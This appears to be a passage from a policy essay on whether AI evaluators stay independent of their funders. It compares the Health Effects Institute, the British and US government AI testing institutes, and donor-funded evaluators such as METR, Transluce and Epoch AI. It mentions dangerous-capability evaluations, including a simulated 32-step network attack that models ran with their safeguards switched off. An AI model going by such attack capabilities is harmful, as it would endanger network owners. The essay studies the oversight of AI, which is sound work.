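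At the House committee's 2011 hearing, Gary Marchant, a law professor, argued that nobody could verify the original studies without access to the underlying data, although HEI had verified them 11 years earlier. In 2013 the same committee subpoenaed the data so that "independent" scientists could examine it (*Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data*, Physics Today, 2013). Some of this was presumably meant to weaken the limits. But O'Keefe had conceded at a National Research Council workshop that a reanalysis by HEI was not a complete substitute for public access. John Graham, a Harvard risk analyst, had welcomed HEI's involvement but still wanted the data made public 15 years later.

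### Slow work on agreed questions

O'Keefe also warned the workshop that a reanalysis could become a tool for delay. The government approved the limits in 1997 without waiting for HEI. If EPA was right that the limits would prevent 15,000 early deaths a year, each year of waiting would have meant about that many more early deaths. HEI's procedures make its findings more credible but also delay them, which is a serious drawback when the danger is immediate.

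HEI is also cautious by design. It takes no policy positions, because its board worries that people would see later findings as a defense of earlier positions. So HEI can report that particles are associated with deaths at some level of exposure, but it won't recommend a limit. Other organizations can recommend one, and HEI would probably lose the industry's trust if it tried. Still, although both sides accept HEI, it has given up one of the most useful things a watchdog can do.

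The sponsors' influence over priorities is a bigger worry. Under the current plan, HEI's research is meant to address needs that its public and private sponsors have identified. A sponsor doesn't have to suppress a finding if it can keep the question off the list, and neither sponsor has an obvious reason to propose a question that would embarrass both. One such question might be whether the agency and the manufacturers both knew for years that an emissions test missed much of the pollution on real roads.

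HEI's record suggests that this filter is fairly loose. It chose three teams to study pollution at very low levels, using data on 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans. Evidence of harm at those levels could justify stricter limits, which vehicle makers had little reason to want. But these studies can't show how many other subjects never reached the plan. A list of the topics HEI considered and dropped, with its reasons, would be more informative than its list of publications.

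### EPA's share since 2025

EPA gave HEI $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). EPA's award for September 2025 to August 2030 is $15 million, according to a copy of the federal record on HigherGov. The average per year fell from $5 million to $3 million, a 40 percent drop before adjusting for inflation.

*HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists EPA and 19 vehicle and engine companies as sponsors of the Health Effects Institute's research program. The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how the companies responded to EPA's smaller award. If they had been matching EPA's $5 million a year and also cut their payments to $3 million, HEI's core income would fall from $10 million to $6 million, a loss twice the size of EPA's cut. If they kept paying $5 million, they would supply 63 percent of core income instead of half.

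This was mild compared with what happened to USAID's grantees that year. The federal record lists the award under goals that include "protecting and bringing back American auto jobs," which suggests that HEI's partnership with carmakers may have helped it keep its grant. The record shows the whole $15 million as obligated, meaning the government has formally committed it, though an agency can still end a grant early.

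EPA's decisions in 2026 may matter more to HEI than the smaller grant, because the agency can follow all of HEI's rules and still make much less use of its results. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported in January that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits. Such calculations are based on research like HEI's. Douglas Dockery, who led the 1993 Six Cities paper, thinks the particle limits survived because the science let people compare the costs with the number of deaths and hospital visits avoided.

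In February EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Repealed the Endangerment Finding and GHG Emissions Standards for Motor Vehicles* (2026). Climate is not HEI's main subject, but if the agency now wants lighter rules for vehicles generally, both of HEI's funders may prefer findings that exhaust is less harmful than scientists had thought.

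There is little sign of drift so far. In 2025 HEI published a study finding that national tailpipe rules had probably reduced adverse birth outcomes, while local measures against traffic congestion had done little. At the end of the year it was still funding research on pollution in marginalized communities. One of its latest calls for proposals is about uncertainty in satellite measurements of air quality, a useful subject that is unlikely to be controversial. One call isn't enough to tell whether HEI is becoming more cautious, and many of the current studies began before the change of government, so the subjects it chooses over the next few years will be better evidence.

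### Opposed funders, equal shares or scientific rules

In *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000) offer a theory that would attribute HEI's success to its opposed funders. They use the term "boundary organization" for an institution that works between science and politics and answers to both. They think such a body becomes stable by answering to opposing authorities rather than by isolating itself from them. HEI was one of their five cases. But being acceptable to both sides doesn't protect an organization from a funder that wants to save money. They also describe the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995 despite its reputation for neutrality, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending.

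HEI's scientific rules could explain its record just as well. Sponsors can't choose the studies or reviewers or stop publication, so they might have had little influence even if they had wanted the same results. In Gujarat, auditors became far more truthful under a single payer, which suggests that opposed funders aren't always necessary. Meta's Oversight Board, which has one funder and strong rules about removing members, has also ruled against that funder many times.

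HEI's rules also work partly because its funders have opposing interests. Both sides have to accept the board, so neither can easily fill it with allies, and the board then appoints everyone else. Two sponsors with the same interests could follow the same procedure and agree on a board that suited them both.

Equal shares seem the least important of the three. If EPA paid 60 percent and the companies 40, losing either would still ruin HEI, mainly because the other could no longer cite its opponent's support as proof that the results were fair. Equal shares may have made the original deal easier to reach, and they prevent arguments about who deserves more say.

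HEI had all three features for most of its history, so its record can't show which of them mattered, or which ones a jointly funded AI evaluator would need to copy. One of its newer programs, on global air pollution, might help answer this. Its supporters include the Clean Air Fund, UNICEF and the World Bank, none of which has an obvious interest in playing down the harm. If outside scientists found its reports as balanced as the ones on vehicle emissions, that would suggest that opposed funders matter less than the theory implies.

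## Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States

The government institutes that test AI models are each funded only by the state, whereas the Health Effects Institute has two sponsors who want different things. Each government institute therefore scores 1 on the Herfindahl index, as Meta's Oversight Board does. But a state has more control over its institute than Meta has over the board, because it can rewrite the institute's purpose, dismiss its director and decide who sees its findings. The state usually also wants its AI industry to grow, so it has an interest in the companies being tested even if it owns no shares in them.

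Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute in November 2023 and removed the word "safety" from its name in 2025. Official statements about each institute's new focus turned out to be a poor guide to what changed. The British institute continued much as before. In the United States, the biggest change came a year after the renaming and affected what the public could read more than what the staff tested.

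### Two institutes, five names

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million. Its job was to test advanced models for dangers ranging from bias and misinformation to a loss of human control. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also said the institute's work would not change. Both statements could be true if the institute had never done much on bias, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

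The US Commerce Department set up its institute at President Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The center is still responsible for testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it must now also guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. This makes it an advocate for companies it tests, which is an awkward role for a watchdog.

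By October 2026 the administration, which now calls AI "super intelligence," had changed the name again:

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Current name | AI Security Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Parent body | Science department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
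| Reports on named models since June 2026 | Continuing | Mostly stopped |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put the American center's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but didn't say over how many years.

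Neither institute has its own statute. Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, so ministers can redirect it without asking Parliament. The commerce secretary has much the same power over the US center. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that the center has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but nobody in the government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to them.

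The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, after four days in the job. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) said many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's background could also have been seen as a conflict of interest, since the center tests Anthropic's models, but the administration presumably knew about it when it appointed him. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then, and having a temporary leader leaves the center in a weak position to resist pressure from the White House.

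### Britain after the renaming

The British institute's later publications show little change in its work. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the US institute before the renaming, and afterwards it continued to test models for dangerous abilities. It also published a general report on trends in advanced AI after the renaming and signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. It funds outside evaluators, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents.

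Britain's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, published a large study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people. Persuasion is closely related to misinformation, one of the institute's founding subjects, and the institute would probably have dropped it if it had narrowed its work to weapons and hacking. This suggests that the institute changed its name but not its practice. That is not certain, because staff may have stopped proposing studies of bias after the name change, which would leave no record.

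The government's other interests are a more plausible source of future pressure. The October 2026 package added £60 million to a fund that invests directly in British AI companies. If the institute tests one of those companies, its funder will have an indirect stake in the result. The package also includes a new laboratory for detecting biological threats, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but ministers who are counting on those credits have a reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models the institute examines.

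Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grew. Part of the difficulty is that the institute depends on access to models built mostly by American companies. This access gives Britain insight into the models, and the institute might lose some of it if its findings became the basis for strict rules.

### American tests and Chinese models

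The US institute's early publications included the joint test of Claude and draft guidance for developers on evaluating and reducing their models' risks. After June 2025 its most prominent reports were about Chinese models. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of a newer DeepSeek model in May 2026. Between those two, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* judged a model from the Chinese company Moonshot to be the most capable yet from China but still behind the leading American models.

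The center had continued to test American models. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that companies had not yet released (Fortune, 2026). The public heard much less about its tests of American models. An administration that wants American AI to win would welcome that imbalance, but there is also an innocent explanation. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the trained model and anyone can download it. Testing an unreleased American model requires the company's cooperation and involves its secrets. Still, the joint report on Claude shows that the institute could test an American company's model by agreement and publish the results.

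Some of the institute's work continued under all three of its names. In February 2025, before the first renaming, it announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the partnership produced its first result in October 2026, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject. Chemical weapons had also concerned the institute under Biden, so the Trump administration's complaint about "censorship" didn't lead the center to abandon them as a topic.

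### The halt in public reports

On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later, the announcement disappeared from the center's website. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that staff had to take it down without being told why, during a dispute over whether civilian or security agencies should test advanced AI. Sources told CNN that the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order.

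President Trump signed that order on June 2. It asks companies to voluntarily share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release. It also tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

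A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story. The officials were reportedly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The worry is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might help someone repeat it, but it is a better reason to leave out details than to withhold whole reports.

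The Associated Press overstated slightly when it wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research." On July 23 the center and the British institute published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5 on average.

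The most alarming result in that report may concern four closed models rather than Kimi K3. They had already completed the attack, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. The report identifies Kimi K3 as a Chinese model that can attack a weakly defended network, but it doesn't name the closed models that are far better at it.

The center has also stopped reporting on a subject the administration specifically asked it to study. The 2025 AI Action Plan told it to examine whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate." Khanna cites press reports that the center's latest evaluations contain nothing on this. So the center wasn't simply publishing whatever made Chinese companies look bad.

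Guidance on methods still appears. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), posted on November 24, invites comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help a person gets from a model ("SI" stands for super intelligence). Publication of results for particular models, which a watchdog exists to provide, has mostly stopped.

It has also become harder to find out how the government tests models. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House declined to give a nonprofit key documents about the voluntary testing process, despite an agreement in September that followed a freedom of information lawsuit. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the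 White House will alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, and both could happen.

### The international network

The institutes' international group went through a similar change. Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. By the end of 2025 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and shifted its focus to how to run evaluations well. Britain coordinates it in 2026.

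The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members, meeting in San Diego, agreed that evaluators should explain their methods, report uncertainty and make their main findings clear to non-specialists. They didn't settle how much to publish when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. The United States was a member, and about six months later its center was under orders to stop publishing most of its findings.

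A later guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave as opposed to what it can do, and how to interpret results. These subjects are among the most important in AI safety and among the hardest to standardize. The guide says the network may cover them in future publications, and automated tests are a sensible place for new evaluators to start. It would look more like drift if the network were still publishing only on automated tests in a few years.

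### Accountability or drift

Arguably, these institutes did not drift, because the people entitled to set their purpose changed it. The governments that renamed them were elected, unlike the Garland Fund or the MacArthur Foundation. In both countries a new party had recently taken office, and its officials openly announced what they wanted from an institute that their opponents had founded. An agency that kept its 2023 priorities regardless of elections would itself be unaccountable. How much a government should worry about bias in AI, for example, is partly a question of values, and elections are a reasonable way to decide it.

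The opposing argument is that an evaluator can't give continuous warning if its subject changes with each government. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It could report that the gap had narrowed only because it had made a similar comparison before. If one government had stopped the tests and the next had restarted them two years later, the institute could have measured the gap but not determined when it had started to narrow. Many of the people who knew how to run the tests would probably have left by then too.

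The argument from accountability supports the 2025 renamings much better than the 2026 halt. The governments announced the new names and gave reasons, but the public learned about the halt from unnamed sources. Voters can't judge how a government handles a danger if they can't see the findings.

Elected officials also disagreed about publishing the center's research. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let the center publish as much of its research as possible, and Khanna complained in August about the missing reports. Congress funds the center, while the executive branch decides how the center uses the money. The state may be a single funder in the accounts, but some of the legislators who vote for the money want the reports that others in government have stopped.

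The British institute shows little sign of mission drift, as defined for the other cases. The US center still runs the tests it was founded to run, so its subject hasn't changed much either. But a watchdog reports publicly on what it examines, and a center that reports mostly to other officials is closer to an in-house adviser. Officials reportedly described the halt in reports on American models as a pause. If the reports don't resume once the government has carried out the June order, it will be hard to avoid calling the change mission drift.

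### A statute, longer funding and a duty to publish

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the US center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

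A statute would prevent a commerce secretary from closing the center or dropping a subject that the law required it to study. But a president could still give the most important tests to another agency, as the June order did. The law also wouldn't protect a director from dismissal unless it set a fixed term and limited the grounds for removal, as Meta did for members of the Oversight Board. A law can also be too specific. One written in 2023 might have listed chatbots' errors in detail and said little about AI agents.

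Funding for several years would make it easier to hire scientists and repeat tests. The bill would authorize $20 million a year but not guarantee it, because Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Britain's extra £120 million is a firmer promise, but a later government could cut what remained of it.

A duty to publish would have made the most difference in June 2026. For example, a law could require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within 90 days of a model's release. The law could let the center withhold details that would help an attacker, as long as it told Congress what it had withheld and why. The Kimi K3 assessment shows this is practical, since it reported how often the model succeeded without explaining how to repeat the attacks. Officials could still have asked for secrecy, but would have had to give a reason on the record.

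The main drawback of a duty to publish results is that some companies might share less, since they share their models voluntarily. Their September 2026 promises to the White House, including those about outside auditors, are also voluntary. The duty would therefore work best alongside a legal power to demand access, which neither institute has.

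## AI evaluators funded by philanthropy

Outside government, many of the organizations that test AI models are nonprofits that depend mainly on donations. A foundation can't rewrite a nonprofit's purpose or dismiss its director the way a minister can with a government institute. But one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, gives far more money to AI safety than any other. Many of the field's donors also have ties, through shares, jobs or family, to the companies the nonprofits examine.

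### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, researches causes and recommends grants. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are married. Grant lists and funders' announcements give a rough idea of what the largest funders of AI safety gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026:

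| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |

By these figures, Coefficient supplied about 75 percent of the six funders' total in 2025 and would supply about 57 percent in 2026. These estimates are rough. Longview's 2026 figure is simply double what it moved in the first half of the year, and the table may count some money twice because funders sometimes give through each other. Evaluators receive only part of this money, since much of it goes to research, training and policy work.

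*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article, estimates that Coefficient has provided only 30 to 40 percent of AI safety funding since 2017. This estimate is probably out of date, because it counts about $336 million from Coefficient over those years, which is less than Coefficient's public AI safety grants for 2025 alone.

The funder itself regards the concentration as a problem. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures had "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and asked others to correct their blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to recognize that AI progress was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

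The same article describes a selection effect, in which some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but may not be a good fit for Good Ventures.

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. A group with that rule and $1 million from other donors can take almost $1 million from Good Ventures, and each additional dollar from other donors lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. Coefficient encourages this and advises more than 20 individual donors on their giving. A grantee records those donors' gifts separately, but if the donors follow Coefficient's recommendations, the grantee still depends on Coefficient's opinion of it.

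### Three evaluators and their rules

METR, which studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, has tightened its donation rules. In an undated fundraising appeal, it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies if these made up less than half its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. By March 2026 it was refusing money from AI company executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* METR added that it was usually much stricter in practice. It now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a company that builds the most advanced models. It has never accepted money from the companies themselves, although it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

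The old limit allowed a lot of dependence, because an evaluator could have taken 49 percent of its income from one company's staff and still complied. The new rule is expensive because METR now turns away money from some of the richest people who care about its work. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and it said in its appeal that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree.

METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. Its published list doesn't name Coefficient, although *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, in 2022. The list gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether METR's funding is spread evenly or comes mostly from one donor. It also includes pooled funds, such as Longview's.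 If an Anthropic employee gives to a pooled fund and its managers then choose METR, the employee arguably hasn't directed the gift.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, accepts donations from employees of AI companies. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 it received 32 percent of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and no money from the companies themselves. The policy, which Transluce wrote to be consistent with an industry standard called AEF-1, lets it accept payment from AI companies for evaluations if both sides disclose the arrangement. As of November 2026, it had done no paid evaluations. Transluce also recuses anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, from evaluating that developer's systems.

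The 38 percent may understate how much of Transluce's money comes from AI wealth. The policy counts donors as company employees only if they worked for the company when they gave, so someone who left Anthropic in June with valuable shares and donated in July would count as an ordinary donor. Getting money from many separate people, as Transluce does from Anthropic's staff, would normally make an organization less dependent. It didn't help emissions testing stations, because their customers all wanted to pass, so whether it helps Transluce depends on what its donors want. Some may be giving because they worry about their own employer and want someone outside to check it.

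Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and creates tests for AI models, depends heavily on Coefficient. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient's nine grants since June 2022 total $47.8 million, and the other donations with published amounts total $2.2 million, so Coefficient gave about 96 percent of the money in those donations and grants combined. Nearly half of Coefficient's funding came in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, which may be meant to last several years.

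Epoch also earns money from consulting and from evaluations for AI companies. It doesn't publish the fees, so Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is lower than 96 percent by an unknown amount. Epoch's clients and partners have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and, for a small pilot, Anthropic.

| | METR | Transluce | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from AI companies | Has accepted none | Allowed with disclosure, none in 2025 | Accepted for some projects |
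| Gifts from AI companies' staff | Refused | Accepted, 38 percent of 2025 revenue | – |
| Shares in AI companies | – | None | Part of a diversified portfolio |
| What it publishes about its donors | Names | Percentages from AI companies and their staff | Names, dates and most amounts |

Epoch says it holds AI and semiconductor stocks because they should rise when its work matters most. This is sensible financial planning, since an organization that tracks AI will probably need more staff if AI grows quickly. But the stocks also give Epoch a small financial stake in the industry it measures.

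### FrontierMath

Epoch learned how damaging late disclosure can be from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that it introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not acknowledge OpenAI's support in its paper on the benchmark until around December 20. That day, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the problems, when earlier models had managed about 2 percent.

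Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI, and public criticism followed in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around when o3 launched. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check the results.

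A funder explicitly required the secrecy. It kept readers from weighing OpenAI's score properly, since they didn't know that OpenAI had access to problems and solutions, which might have raised the score. It also kept the mathematicians from choosing whether to help an AI company. But there is no sign that Epoch changed a result. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10 percent, well below the figure OpenAI had announced. The two tests differed in several ways, so this doesn't show that the first score was false, but an evaluator trying to please OpenAI could have chosen not to publish the lower one.

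Epoch AI now commits to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry," which covers both disclosures missing in 2024. It also says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a partner. Two months after the controversy, Coefficient gave Epoch $70,000 to improve the benchmark.

Epoch still works with OpenAI on FrontierMath and lists two such projects in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. In the same year, Epoch used FrontierMath to evaluate a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Google therefore has a reason to care how much of the benchmark OpenAI has seen, and that interest may protect the test better than Epoch's promise does.

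### Donors with shares in AI companies

METR's rules bar gifts from AI companies and their current staff, but not from foundations that own AI shares, which have an indirect stake in what METR finds. Bass (2026) claimed on X in September that Good Ventures Foundation's Anthropic stock had risen in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion, and that it now made up most of the foundation's portfolio. Bass concluded that METR was in effect on Anthropic's payroll.

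Bass's figure is unconfirmed. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarizes the foundation's public tax returns up to June 2024, when it had $7.94 billion in assets, but doesn't list individual investments. Most of the rise in Anthropic's value came later, with the company valued at $380 billion in February 2026 and $1.5 trillion when it went public in November. The foundation plausibly holds some stake, because Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors, but he and Tuna could hold the shares through a different entity.

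If the figure were right, a 1 percent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the foundation $77 million, more than Coefficient has ever given Epoch. But the connection to any one evaluator is weak. A critical report would have to lower the share price of a $1.5 trillion company, and the foundation would have to give less as a result. The cut would be spread over grants for global health, animal welfare and many other causes. Bass's argument is weakest for METR, which doesn't list Coefficient among its donors.

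A more realistic danger is that people at a foundation whose wealth depends on Anthropic come to see the company's success as good for the world, and choose grantees who agree. Giving the shares to charity wouldn't remove this danger, because although the donor could no longer profit from them, the charity's future grants would still depend on their price.

Other funders besides Good Ventures have such a connection. In May 2021, Anthropic announced that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had led its first investment round, of $124 million. The other investors included Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures. Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt finance Schmidt Sciences. So four of the six largest funders of AI safety have links to Anthropic's first investors, and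 a fifth, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large part of OpenAI. Some of Anthropic's first investors may have since sold their shares. METR doesn't take money from Coefficient, but it probably still has indirect stakes because it receives money from Schmidt Sciences and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations.

This also affects how to interpret Coefficient's falling share. An evaluator with grants from five of these funders would look well diversified on the Herfindahl index, but a collapse in the value of AI companies could hurt most of those funders at once.

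Charities are about to have access to far more AI wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion when the company went public, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the money may go to other causes, such as global health. But even 1 percent of the co-founders' promised gifts would give evaluators more than Coefficient expects to spend on all of AI safety in 2026.

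Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, Transformer reported. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, said that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do such reviews. An evaluator that gets a third of its revenue from those employees might not meet the requirement, depending on how Anthropic interprets "financial interest."

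### Marriages, careers and the attacks of 2026

Karnofsky is also the most prominent example of personal ties between funders and AI companies. He co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports no evidence that his job at Anthropic has influenced Coefficient's grants. Still, a Coefficient employee deciding whether to support a harsh critic of Anthropic would be deciding whether to support criticism of a co-founder's employer.

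AI evaluators' outside ties have become a political problem for them. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in September that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics also objected to the groups' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good.

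METR drew particular attention because it had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that it takes no money from the leading AI companies. AI companies and safety officials also said that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at the companies are well suited to evaluating models.

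The dates matter, because nobody can favor a board their spouse hasn't yet joined, but a careful recusal rule would also cover the period when such an appointment was under discussion. The argument about expertise is harder to dismiss. An evaluator who had never worked with anyone from an AI company would have few conflicts of interest but might not know where to look for problems. HEI compromised by excluding only people its sponsors currently employed.

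The most detailed criticism came in November, after the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations, published a letter on the terms under which outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. One condition was that companies use evaluators who are "meaningfully independent." Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, questioned whether the Forum's own members qualify.

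Bak-Coleman mapped the connections among AI companies, charities linked to effective altruism and the Forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move between all three. Page Hedley, for example, runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI, Longview and a Georgetown University research center that received effective altruist funding. Bak-Coleman acknowledges a few exceptions among the members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

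Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's own conflict of interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment." METR wrote the test for conflicts among staff working on a particular assessment, so applying it to the funding of a whole field goes beyond its original purpose, but the question is still fair. Bak-Coleman compares the situation to an imaginary evaluator of oil companies, "Cleaner Futures," funded by a charity, "Carboniferous Giving," whose donors had invested in BP and Shell. Few people would trust the evaluator's reports on oil spills without knowing a good deal more.

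The comparison with a charity set up to protect the oil industry overlooks a difference in what the donors want. Such a charity would presumably pay for reassuring reports, but Coefficient and its predecessor have spent about ten years paying people to warn that AI could be catastrophic. Funding these warnings is not an obvious way to protect an investment in AI. It might help Anthropic if frightened customers and governments preferred the company with the most careful reputation, but that explanation is more complicated than the one about oil.

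Bak-Coleman expects some to reply that certain billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former company employees have sold theirs. Bak-Coleman argues that neither step would resolve the concern, because public trust depends on how the arrangement looks as well as on whether anyone influenced anything. This is right about legitimacy, and OCCRP's experience with its American grants supports it. But an evaluator can do accurate work that the public has reason to distrust, so a loss of legitimacy doesn't show mission drift.

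Such criticism may also lead to worse arrangements. The alternatives Curi describes include businesses that already evaluate AI systems for paying clients, such as the defense contractor Booz Allen. If officials reject evaluators because their donors own AI shares, and turn instead to companies that AI developers choose and pay, they would replace an indirect conflict of interest with a direct one.

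### One large buyer of evaluations

A monopsony is a market with many sellers and one dominant buyer. In a town with one big employer, for example, workers who dislike the wages have nowhere else to work. Grantmaking in AI safety is similar in some ways. If Coefficient turns an evaluator down, few other funders could replace its money, and all the other funders combined gave much less than Coefficient in 2025.

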